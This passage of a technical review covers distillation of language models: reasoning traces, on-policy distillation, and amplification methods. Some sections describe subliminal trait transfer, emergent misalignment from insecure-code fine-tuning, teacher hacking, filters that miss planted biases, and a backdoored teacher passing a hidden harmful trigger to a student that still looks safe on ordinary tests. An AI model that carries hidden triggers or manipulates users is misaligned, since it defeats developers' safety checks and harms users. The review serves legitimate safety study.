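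In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on 817 solved problems and raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. *LIMO* and *s1* report different starting scores for the same model on the same test, so their results are not precise. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the difference between 1,000 and 59,000 examples in *s1* is a single problem. Still, gains of 20 to 40 points are much too large to be chance.

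Both projects started with a 32-billion-parameter model that had already been instruction-tuned. Smaller students have continued to improve with far more data. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build such a dataset, which ended with 1.2 million examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter student scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points above DeepSeek's student of the same size. The experiments found that taking up to 16 answers to each question from the teacher helped. Removing wrong answers made no clear difference, which agrees with Hou and colleagues' finding that a student can learn from failed attempts.

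Open projects in 2026 have extended the method to longer tasks. These tasks can need far more than a thousand examples, as SWE-Master's software-repair model did.

### Why the two sets of results agree

In 2023, students trained on ChatGPT's answers, most of which gave a result and perhaps a short explanation. The computation that produced the result took place inside the network and was missing from the training text. In 2025, students trained on reasoning traces, which put much of that computation into words.

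Suppose the prompt is to multiply 17 by 24. If the demonstration is just "408", the student has to learn to do the whole multiplication in one step or memorise the answer. If the demonstration reads "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", a small model can already do each step, and the student only has to learn to write the steps in order. The same method then works for other numbers.

A student model that hasn't seen a fact, such as the capital of Tanzania, can't derive it through such steps, and a demonstration that states the fact teaches at most that one. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on many unfamiliar facts can even make a model less accurate on others. The 2023 tests relied heavily on knowledge, while the 2025 tests were mostly about mathematics, so some of the contrast comes from the choice of benchmark.

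The base models also changed. When Ye and colleagues trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the LIMO examples, it solved only about a tenth of the AIME problems. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on far more mathematics and could use the examples much better, as Gudibande and colleagues had predicted for stronger base models. However, some of the high scores may reflect memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that a Qwen2.5 mathematics model could complete the text of more than half of the MATH500 problems from their opening part, so those problems were probably in its pretraining data.

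Teachers of this kind also write out failed attempts and checks, which human experts seldom do. A mathematician's published proof, for example, leaves them out. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, short human solutions lowered a student's scores, while a larger model's solutions raised them. Yu and colleagues describe work by Chandra and colleagues in which students learned better from reasoning that a language model had paraphrased, even with errors in it, than from solutions constructed by hand. Human experts could write out their failed attempts too, but few developers would pay $95 an hour for it.

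### Why the strongest teacher is not always the best

Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests they were training for.

Part of the explanation may be how probable the teacher's text is under the student model, since the standard loss pushes hardest on improbable tokens, even when they differ only in wording. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected answers to each prompt from several teachers and trained the student on the one to which it assigned the highest probability. This raised the average benchmark score by up to 13.8 percentage points over training on the strongest teacher's answers. The rule has a limit, because the most probable text is what the student would have written without a teacher.

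Long solutions cause another difficulty because a strong model often starts on one approach, abandons it and tries others. The student has to learn when to abandon an approach as well as what to write next, and this may require a judgement that it cannot make. It may then copy the changes of direction without making progress. Ren and colleagues' smallest student behaved much like this, as its answers stayed very long while its mathematics score fell.

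Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not reliably benefit from long solutions or larger teachers, and often learned more from shorter, simpler solutions. Results from larger models are mixed. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which longer traces were better, and one by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose with length and then fell. In that study, the best length was longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models. A capable model may need fewer steps, whereas a very weak one cannot stay coherent through a long argument.

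### On-policy distillation step by step

All of these students learned from text that another model had written. In on-policy distillation, the student first writes its own answer to a prompt. The teacher processes that answer in a single pass and computes the probability of each possible next token at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The updated student then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. This method addresses the accumulation of errors that Ross and Bagnell analysed.

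Write p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's. The loss is

L = E[Σₜ KL(p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))]

where the average is over answers y that the student samples. This is the reverse KL, since the student's distribution now comes first. The forward KL, which ordinary fine-tuning minimises, has the teacher's first.

To see the difference on a single token, suppose the student has written "so the total is", and the right total is 12. For the next token, the student gives "12" a probability of 0.60, the wrong answer "14" 0.38, and "a", as in "a dozen", 0.02. The teacher gives them 0.70, 0.02 and 0.28. The table shows how much each token contributes to the two divergences, and how much a training step of size 1 would change its logit.

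| Next token | Student p | Teacher q | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Push, reverse | Push, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.092 | 0.108 | +0.68 | +0.10 |
| 14 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.119 | −0.059 | −0.75 | −0.36 |
| a | 0.02 | 0.28 | −0.053 | 0.739 | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.974 | 0.788 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the reverse KL comes from "14", which the student often generates and the teacher almost never does. The update moves probability from "14" to "12" and does little for "a dozen". Most of the forward KL comes from "a", which begins a wording that has high probability under the teacher but that the student rarely generates. A small student that cannot reproduce the teacher's full range of answers therefore does better by minimising the reverse KL, which lets it keep one good way of answering. However, it learns little about good answers that it almost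 never generates.

Computing the full divergence requires comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a form that takes less compute because it uses only the token the student sampled. That token's weight, log q − log p, serves as the student's reward. In the example, "14" gets a weight of −2.94, "12" gets +0.15 and "a" gets +2.64. The average of these weights, based on how often the student samples each token, is −0.974, which is minus the reverse KL.

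The method resembles reinforcement learning with a score for every token instead of one for the whole answer. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities but not the correct answer. Companies that sell access to their models usually hide these probabilities, so a developer can fine-tune on text from a competitor's model but normally cannot use this method with it.

### Accuracy and computation

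Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, tested the method on T5 students with 77 to 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as earlier forms of distillation in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in school mathematics. It took 1.8 to 2.2 times as much computation as training on a fixed set of answers, because the student had to generate text during training. In summarisation, the method did better with 5% of the prompts than ordinary distillation did with all of them.

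*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports results for a larger model. The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen3-8B base model on solutions to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B then raised the score to 70%. The researchers estimated that reaching 70% by further fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions would have taken 2 million prompts. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth of the computation that fine-tuning would have needed if the solutions already existed, and a thirtieth if the teacher still had to generate them. Both ratios are extrapolations, because no one carried out the larger fine-tuning run.

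Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, starting from a student that had learned from fixed solutions and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800. These figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which is reasonable only if the developer already has a teacher or will use it for many students.

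The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen3-8B assistant on internal company documents, and its score for following explicit instructions dropped from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original assistant brought it back up to 83%, and the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

Distillation does not always match reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter translation model by reinforcement learning, averaged its weights with those of the fine-tuned version, and used the result to teach smaller models. They also trained the small models directly, using the same procedure as for the teacher. On one test across 46 languages, distillation gave the 1B model about half the gain from direct training and the 4B model about four-fifths. This test favours direct training, because the network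 that scored it also supplied part of the reward in reinforcement learning. On a second test, which compared the translations with human ones, the two 4B models scored 90.8 and 90.9.

### Scores on text the teacher would not write

A teacher that solves problems well from scratch may give poor guidance partway through a student's attempt. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that teachers solved substantially fewer problems when continuing a student's partial solution than when starting afresh, even if the student had written only a little. On-policy distillation uses the teacher's probabilities at such points in the student's own attempts.

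The problem can grow during training. In *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) had the teacher complete two partial solutions to each prompt, one written by the student and one by the teacher. They then rated both completions with a model that scores reasoning steps. By the end of training, the completion of the student's text scored clearly lower on about 24% of prompts. If the teacher fails to penalise a flaw such as repetition, the student keeps producing it, and it becomes more common in later rounds. A 4-billion-parameter student's answers averaged about 16,300 tokens on every benchmark, so most had probably reached the length limit.

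The simplest remedy is to shorten the answers used in training. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, a student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 22.5% on eight mathematics benchmarks before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 30.8% and plain on-policy distillation to 39.4%. A variant that cut off the student's training answers at 4,096 tokens reached 44.5%.

Ma and colleagues' own method instead uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to reach correct answers from the student's partial solutions, then lets the teacher take over for short stretches while the student is writing. The student averaged 47.7%, compared with 45.4% for a similar method with an ordinary teacher, and the advantage held across three random seeds. But the extra training improved the teacher's accuracy on partial solutions by only 2.55 points over a teacher trained in the usual way, so much of the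 difficulty remains.

Chen and colleagues change the text that both models see. They sample from a blend of the two models, with probabilities proportional to

p^(1−η) q^η

where η sets the teacher's share. With η at 0.5, the "14" in the earlier example falls from 0.38 to 0.11, and "a" rises from 0.02 to 0.09. The text remains close to what the student would write but contains fewer of the turns that the teacher would never take. For the 4-billion-parameter student, the average on eight benchmarks rose from 28.5% with plain on-policy distillation to 35.4%, and answers became 41% shorter. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, the gain was only about 1.5 points.

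Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, question whether the student has to keep writing new answers. They sampled answers once, from the student before training, and had the teacher score them once. The student then trained on this stored set with the same loss as the usual method. Stored answers gave better results in 14 of 17 pairs of students and teachers, and were at most 2.6 points worse in the other three. Training was up to 11.4 times as fast.

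The benefit depended on how similar the two models were at the start. Zhao and colleagues measured this similarity as the share of tokens that the models' 64 most probable tokens had in common at every position. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on four sets of competition problems.

| Student and teacher | Shared tokens | Before training | New answers | Stored answers | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
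| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B | 62.5% | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2, its mathematics specialist | 89.3% | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

The 26.2% in the first row comes from another group's paper, so that comparison is less reliable than the others. Across all 17 pairs, the correlation between shared tokens and the advantage of stored answers was −0.73. To explain this, Zhao and colleagues propose that a student unlike its teacher writes longer and stranger answers as training goes on, whereas stored answers stay short enough for the teacher to judge.

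They also found that, for the same total number of training tokens, the student learned more from complete stored answers than from the first quarter, half or three-quarters of a larger number of answers. The end of a solution contains useful steps too, and cutting it off helps mainly when the teacher's scores there have become unreliable. Training on the teacher's own answers instead of the stored student answers gave worse results, so it still matters that the student wrote the text.

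### Teachers that resemble the student

A larger teacher may add little in on-policy distillation. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with two teachers from its own family. The larger teacher averaged 73.8% on six mathematics tests and the smaller one 62.0%, but their students scored almost the same, at 43.2% and 42.9%. A third teacher, from Xiaomi's MiMo family, brought the same student model to 50.7%.

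Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, compared larger teachers with copies of the student model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters learned a good deal from these copies but very little from teachers with 7 and 14 billion parameters, although the larger teachers had higher scores.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues looked at where each teacher differed most from the student. The siblings' strongest corrections fell more often at the openings of sentences and at decisions about what to do next, while the larger teachers' fell more often on technical content, such as digits and mathematical facts. A student can readily learn to check its work more often, but it may be unable to produce a fact it hasn't learned.

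Corrections can also cancel each other out. If g is the change in the weights that the teacher's probabilities call for at one position, the agreement between positions is

C = ‖E[g]‖² / E[‖g‖²]

C is 1 when two equal changes point in the same direction and 0 when they point in opposite directions. Opposite changes cancel, so the student stays where it was however strongly the teacher disagrees with it. Hong and colleagues use C, together with a measure of how easily the student's weights can produce each correction, to tell early in training whether a run is likely to stall.

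Much of the disagreement between teacher and student is about wording. Fang and colleagues compared their log-probabilities on 8,192 answers and found an average difference of 1.23 for style and formatting tokens and 0.35 for mathematical tokens. In sampled-token distillation, this difference sets the size of the update, so the average style token has 3.5 times as much influence as the average mathematical token. But there were about eight times as many mathematical tokens, so mathematics still received roughly twice as much total weight.

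Fang and colleagues then based the size of each update instead on how far the student's own earlier training had moved each token's probability from the base model's. They kept the update only where the teacher's signal pointed in the same direction. With the smaller Qwen teacher, the 1.7B student's score rose from 42.9% to 52.6%, and all five pairs they tested gained between 7.8 and 10.4 points. One 8B student scored higher on average than its 30B teacher. Because the method only strengthens what the student has already begun to learn, it could hardly work on a base model without that earlier training.

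A weak student model may need to learn from fixed answers before on-policy distillation. Hong and colleagues found that on-policy distillation alone could make weak Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 students write worse, because their attempts soon became too confused for the teacher to correct. After enough training on the teacher's solutions, the same method produced large gains, even where this first stage had hardly changed the students' accuracy. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that a first stage on the teacher's text lowered the final score in two pairs of models. Their students had already been instruction-tuned and could write coherent solutions, so they needed less preparation, and the extra training could disturb more of their existing behaviour.

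## Unintended traits that pass through training examples

Developers usually check a teacher's answers one at a time and keep those that are correct and well written. In experiments since 2025, students have still picked up preferences and harmful habits from examples that showed no visible sign of them or were faulty in only one narrow way. Researchers planted the trait on purpose in most of these experiments, so the results are better evidence of what can pass from teacher to student than of how often it happens in ordinary training.

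### A favourite animal in a list of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated their main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). The teacher is an ordinary model with a system prompt that tells it, for example, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The researchers ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and software discards any reply that contains anything else. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that this filter removed 23–38% of the number data in the original study. A student that starts from the same model then trains on the remaining lists with the standard loss, without the system prompt. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal.

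Training on numbers might itself change a model's answers, so a control student trains on lists from the same model without the owl prompt. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 lists. Students based on Qwen2.5-7B named several of the target animals more often than the control did, as in the original study. The effect was larger for politicians. A control student named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a Trump-favouring teacher named him in about 78%.

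Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning, and when its trait was a harmful disposition. But the effect varies widely. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B, and found that some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a clear effect from prompted teachers in only one of four models, and none when the trait was a whole claim, such as "AI is superior to humans".

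### The argument from a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why a student might move towards its teacher even on unrelated data. Suppose that training on owls shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount d from the starting point it shares with the student. On number prompts, the teacher's outputs then change by about Jd, where J contains the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this step with the teacher's shift is

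d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

and a squared length cannot be negative. If d was itself a gradient step that made "owl" more probable, a small enough step by the student will not make "owl" less probable, and will usually make it more so.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the owl training changes the teacher's by 0.3 and 0.1. The output on a number prompt changes by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by −2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output rises by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. To match it, a student with the same starting weights moves them in proportion to 0.1 and −0.2. Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product with the teacher's shift is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which is still positive. A student with different starting weights has different derivatives, so the dot product is no longer guaranteed to be positive.

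The guarantee covers one small step towards a teacher whose weights have changed. A teacher changed only by a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it directly. Blank and colleagues propose that the system prompt acts like a steering vector, a direction added to the activations, and that the student learns an approximation of this vector from the numbers.

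Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which seemed to confirm that transfer requires shared starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using small Pythia models whose starting weights and pretraining could be varied separately. They trained thousands of students and counted those that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table gives the share of students that met this criterion and their median gain over matched controls, in percentage points.

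| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these shares are well above chance, so the effect does not require a shared start, although a shared start makes it far stronger. The medians exclude students that did not beat every control, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. Choosing a teacher from another model family therefore considerably reduces the risk but does not remove it.

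### Adapters, data and context

Most of these experiments trained students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions it can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

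Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this conclusion. Low ranks need higher learning rates, and when they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. However, they chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, so 87% is closer to a maximum than to a typical result.

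Transfer also increased with penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values and with more lists, though repeating the same lists did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that all these conditions favour simple solutions. A student with little freedom to fit thousands of arbitrary numbers one by one may do better by adopting the one preference that influenced them all. Training all the weights had the same effect only with far more lists. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters.

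The trait may appear only in the setting where the student trained. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model whose favourite animal was the wolf, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned "wolf" in 97.9% of its answers about a favourite animal, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tests a student under one system prompt could miss a trait that appears under another. Feng and colleagues found that a developer can also miss a trait by asking only for one-word answers, because some students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's animal in stories and everyday replies.

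### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used training examples that, unlike the number lists, had a visible but narrow fault. They fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security weaknesses, and the models then gave toxic or otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

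Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code in examples that presented it as educational. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause it. In the harmful examples, the assistant gives an unsafe program to a user who did not ask for one, whereas in the educational examples it does what the user wants. Automatic tests that only check a program's output would pass many of the insecure answers, because insecure code can still produce the right result.

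One explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model to represent hostile or deceptive characters, and that fine-tuning makes those representations more active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such representations, or features, in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened others related to safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening a single feature in an ordinary model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned the models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

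Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the damage is more local than a change of character would be. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each of 822 test prompts were from the average for the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to that average. The mean rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Giving a model an evil system prompt instead of fine-tuning it produced no such pattern.

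The correlation is less precise than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be worse. Their automatic judge's scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.6.

Their experiment on format is more direct evidence. They rewrote bad medical advice as programs that applied the same false rules, and made similar changes to other datasets. Training examples in code format caused much less misalignment than examples with the same content in the form of advice, with an average reduction of 52.5%. The test questions were closer to requests for advice than to requests for code. The direction in activation space associated with misalignment was similar between models trained on medical advice and models trained on financial advice (cosine similarity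 0.77), but unrelated between models trained on medical advice and models trained on insecure code (−0.04).

These results are hard to reconcile with a complete switch to an evil persona, but they don't rule out Vetter and colleagues' features, which may become active mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. Either way, a test on a few unrelated questions can underestimate the harm, so developers should also test with questions similar in form and subject to the fine-tuning data.

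### Moving closer to the teacher and further from the truth

A teacher with no planted trait still has faults, because it only approximates the people or text it learned from. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) tested for "teacher hacking", in which a student comes closer to its teacher while moving away from what the teacher was meant to represent. Teacher hacking is hard to measure against human experts, because nobody knows the probability that an expert would give each possible answer.

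Tiapkin and colleagues therefore used a model with 3 billion parameters, the oracle, in place of the expert. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million on the oracle's answers to 25,000 summarisation prompts. They then trained the student for 50 epochs on the teacher's token probabilities for a fixed set of 200,000 answers. On separate prompts, they used divergences such as KL to measure how far the student was from the teacher and from the oracle.

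The student's distance to the teacher kept falling, while its distance to the oracle fell at first and then rose. The student became better at matching the teacher on new prompts, whereas in ordinary overfitting it would have become worse. A developer who measured only this match would therefore have seen no problem.

More varied text solved the problem. The distance to the oracle did not rise when the teacher or the student wrote new answers throughout training, or when training on the fixed set stopped after one to three epochs. For a fixed set of a given size, many prompts with one answer each worked better than fewer prompts with several answers each. When prompts were limited, generating more answers to each also helped.

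The distance to the teacher also gave a warning sign of teacher hacking that can be measured without an oracle. With new answers, this distance fell along a straight line on a log-log plot against training time, but with the fixed set it departed from that line at about the time teacher hacking began.

New answers prevent the later deterioration but do not correct the teacher's own mistakes. The teacher's guidance may also be worse if the student writes the answers, since Ma and colleagues found that teachers were less accurate when continuing a student's text. The models in the experiment were small, and distance to an oracle is not the same as accuracy on a task. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, for example, training for eight epochs on fixed solutions gave better test scores than training for one.

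### What filtering can miss

A filter that checks each example works when the fault is in the example, such as a wrong answer or an insecure line of code. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate number lists from a teacher model that favored pandas from control lists. Its AUC was 0.53, which means that, given one list of each kind, it would pick out the teacher's list 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

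A trait may be easier to detect in a whole dataset than in any single list. If the 53% accuracy reflects a real difference, 10,000 independent comparisons would give about 5,300 correct choices, six standard errors above chance. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in a teacher's lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. These artificial lists produced 40–92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Comparing number frequencies across a dataset might therefore expose some traits, but only if the developer has similar data from a teacher without the trait.

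The signal can also be concentrated in a few tokens. Schrodi and colleagues found that it depends on "divergence tokens", where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that five tokens per sequence held about 67% of the measured preference signal for owls and 71% for malicious responses. Leaving such tokens out of the loss weakens transfer, but a developer needs to know which biases to compare in order to find them.

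Ordinary prose gives a trait more ways to reach the student. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher that favored a target such as the United Kingdom answered everyday requests. A second model, which was told the target, removed answers with even subtle signs of the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired it, including students from other model families. Later readers could often find traces of the preference in those answers, so the filter may have been too weak. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used stricter checks on paraphrases that kept the original meaning, and two of five animal preferences still passed strongly to the student.

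Selection alone can transmit a bias, even if no biased model wrote any of the text. Aden-Ali and colleagues took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from an existing dataset and scored each pair by how much a biasing system prompt s favours the preferred answer:

w = [log p(good | x, s) − log p(bad | x, s)] − [log p(good | x) − log p(bad | x)]

Suppose the four log-probabilities are, in order, −38, −41, −40 and −42. The good answer leads by 2 without the system prompt and by 3 with it, so w is 1. A student trained by DPO on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the system prompt's bias. The pairs in this experiment were selected deliberately, but a model that filters training data could conceivably have a similar effect by accident.

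In on-policy distillation, filtering the text can fail to stop a trait from reaching the student, because the trait passes through the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues removed every text that mentioned the target animal or related words, and the student still picked up the teacher's preference for that animal. Leaving 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when teacher and student came from the same model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a teacher with a hidden trigger taught a student to behave harmfully whenever the trigger appeared. The student refused harmful requests without the trigger more often than before, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. The attack required an altered teacher and prompts containing the trigger,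 and the survey notes that it is not evidence that such triggers arise on their own.

The same caution applies to most of this evidence. Researchers chose strong, simple traits and often small students, and several adjusted the training to make transfer visible. An unaltered teacher's tendencies are probably weaker and mixed with many others. But unintended changes also occur without any planted trait. For example, Ren and colleagues' model complied with far more harmful requests after training on correct mathematical solutions. Comparing the model's behaviour before and after training revealed this change, which no check of the mathematics would have predicted.

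## How a strong teacher is trained when experts cannot demonstrate the task

A student model can learn from a stronger teacher, but the strongest model has no better model to learn from. Experts can write demonstrations for it only on tasks they can do themselves. As the model improves, its best answers may become better than anything an expert could write, or too long and difficult for an expert to check. Researchers have tried replacing expert demonstrations with automatic checks, with written principles that the model applies to its own answers, and with answers from a person who has help from copies of the model.

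In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Nobody can reliably judge a design for a city's transit system, because its effects take years to appear and depend on more details than one person can take in. A developer might train on a quicker measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but the model may then learn to manipulate users.

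### Breaking a task into parts

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, which relies on people being able to split a question they cannot answer into easier ones. Four processes run at the same time:

1. An expert receives a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to the current model, X, and uses X's replies to answer the original question. Software records every decision.
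2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict the expert's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes the expert's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, which leave out the subquestions.

The fourth process trains the model, X, by supervised learning on demonstrations from H′, an imitation of the expert that is assisted by copies of X. As X improves, it helps H′ produce better demonstrations. Using H′ saves expert time because learning how to split questions takes far fewer examples than learning to answer them.

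One of the test tasks was to apply a permutation many times. A permutation σ sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, and no two items to the same place. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 6 and 6 to 1. The question is where 1 ends up after five applications, written σ⁵(1). The expert can look up a single application of σ and knows two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

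σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

At first X answers at random, but the expert can find σ²(1) with two lookups, which return 4 and then 2. X learns second and third powers from answers like this one. The expert can then find σ⁵(1) by asking X for σ²(1), which is 2, and for σ²(2), which is 5, and looking up σ(5), which is 8. X trains on the final answer, 8, and learns to give it directly. Once X can compute powers up to 7, the expert can use it to find powers up to 15, and two more doublings reach 63. The expert never asks more than three questions at a time.

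Christiano and colleagues tested the method on this task and four others, such as finding the shortest path through a network. X learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed 7,000 calls to the expert for the permutation task and between 6,000 and 24,000 for each of the others, while training on the true answers used tens of millions of examples.

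However, the "expert" in every task was a short program with a built-in method for splitting the questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore do not show whether people can split real tasks. The training questions must also cover every subquestion that might come up, which was easy to arrange for permutations but would be much harder for transit design.

Errors can accumulate too. A power between 32 and 63 depends on 16 answers about second or third powers. If X gets 99% of those right and makes no other mistakes, about 85% of its top-level answers will be right, compared with 44% if it gets 95% right. In the experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next, possibly because X learned the underlying rule from many examples, so scattered errors in the training answers did little harm. A consistent error in how the expert splits questions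 would not cancel out.

A more basic objection is that some tasks may not split into subquestions. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the theoretical limit of the method as an enormous tree of people who consult one another. If a problem takes a flash of insight that such a tree cannot reproduce, the trained model will not have that insight either. Christiano and colleagues reply that organisations often outperform individuals, and that X can learn from the help even if it makes answers only slightly better. But colleagues in an organisation can share what they know about the whole project, whereas a separate copy of X answers each subquestion.

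Later work gives some support to the objection. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes human decomposition as hard to extend to complex tasks and proposes training a strong model to decompose them instead. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a study in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks were about the topic of a conversation, not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Correct answers to every subtask can therefore leave the original question unanswered.

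### Training on the model's own successes

If a program can check the final answer, nobody has to split the question. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero use expert iteration. A search through possible moves finds better ones than the network would choose alone, the network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. The system needs no human teacher because the rules determine who won.

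*STaR* (2022) applied a similar loop to language models. The developer needs questions with known answers, but only a few worked solutions, which go in the prompt as examples. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to each question, and software keeps the attempts that reach the right answer. When the model fails, it receives the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. Fine-tuning on both kinds of solution produces a better model, which repeats the process. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports gains comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times as large.

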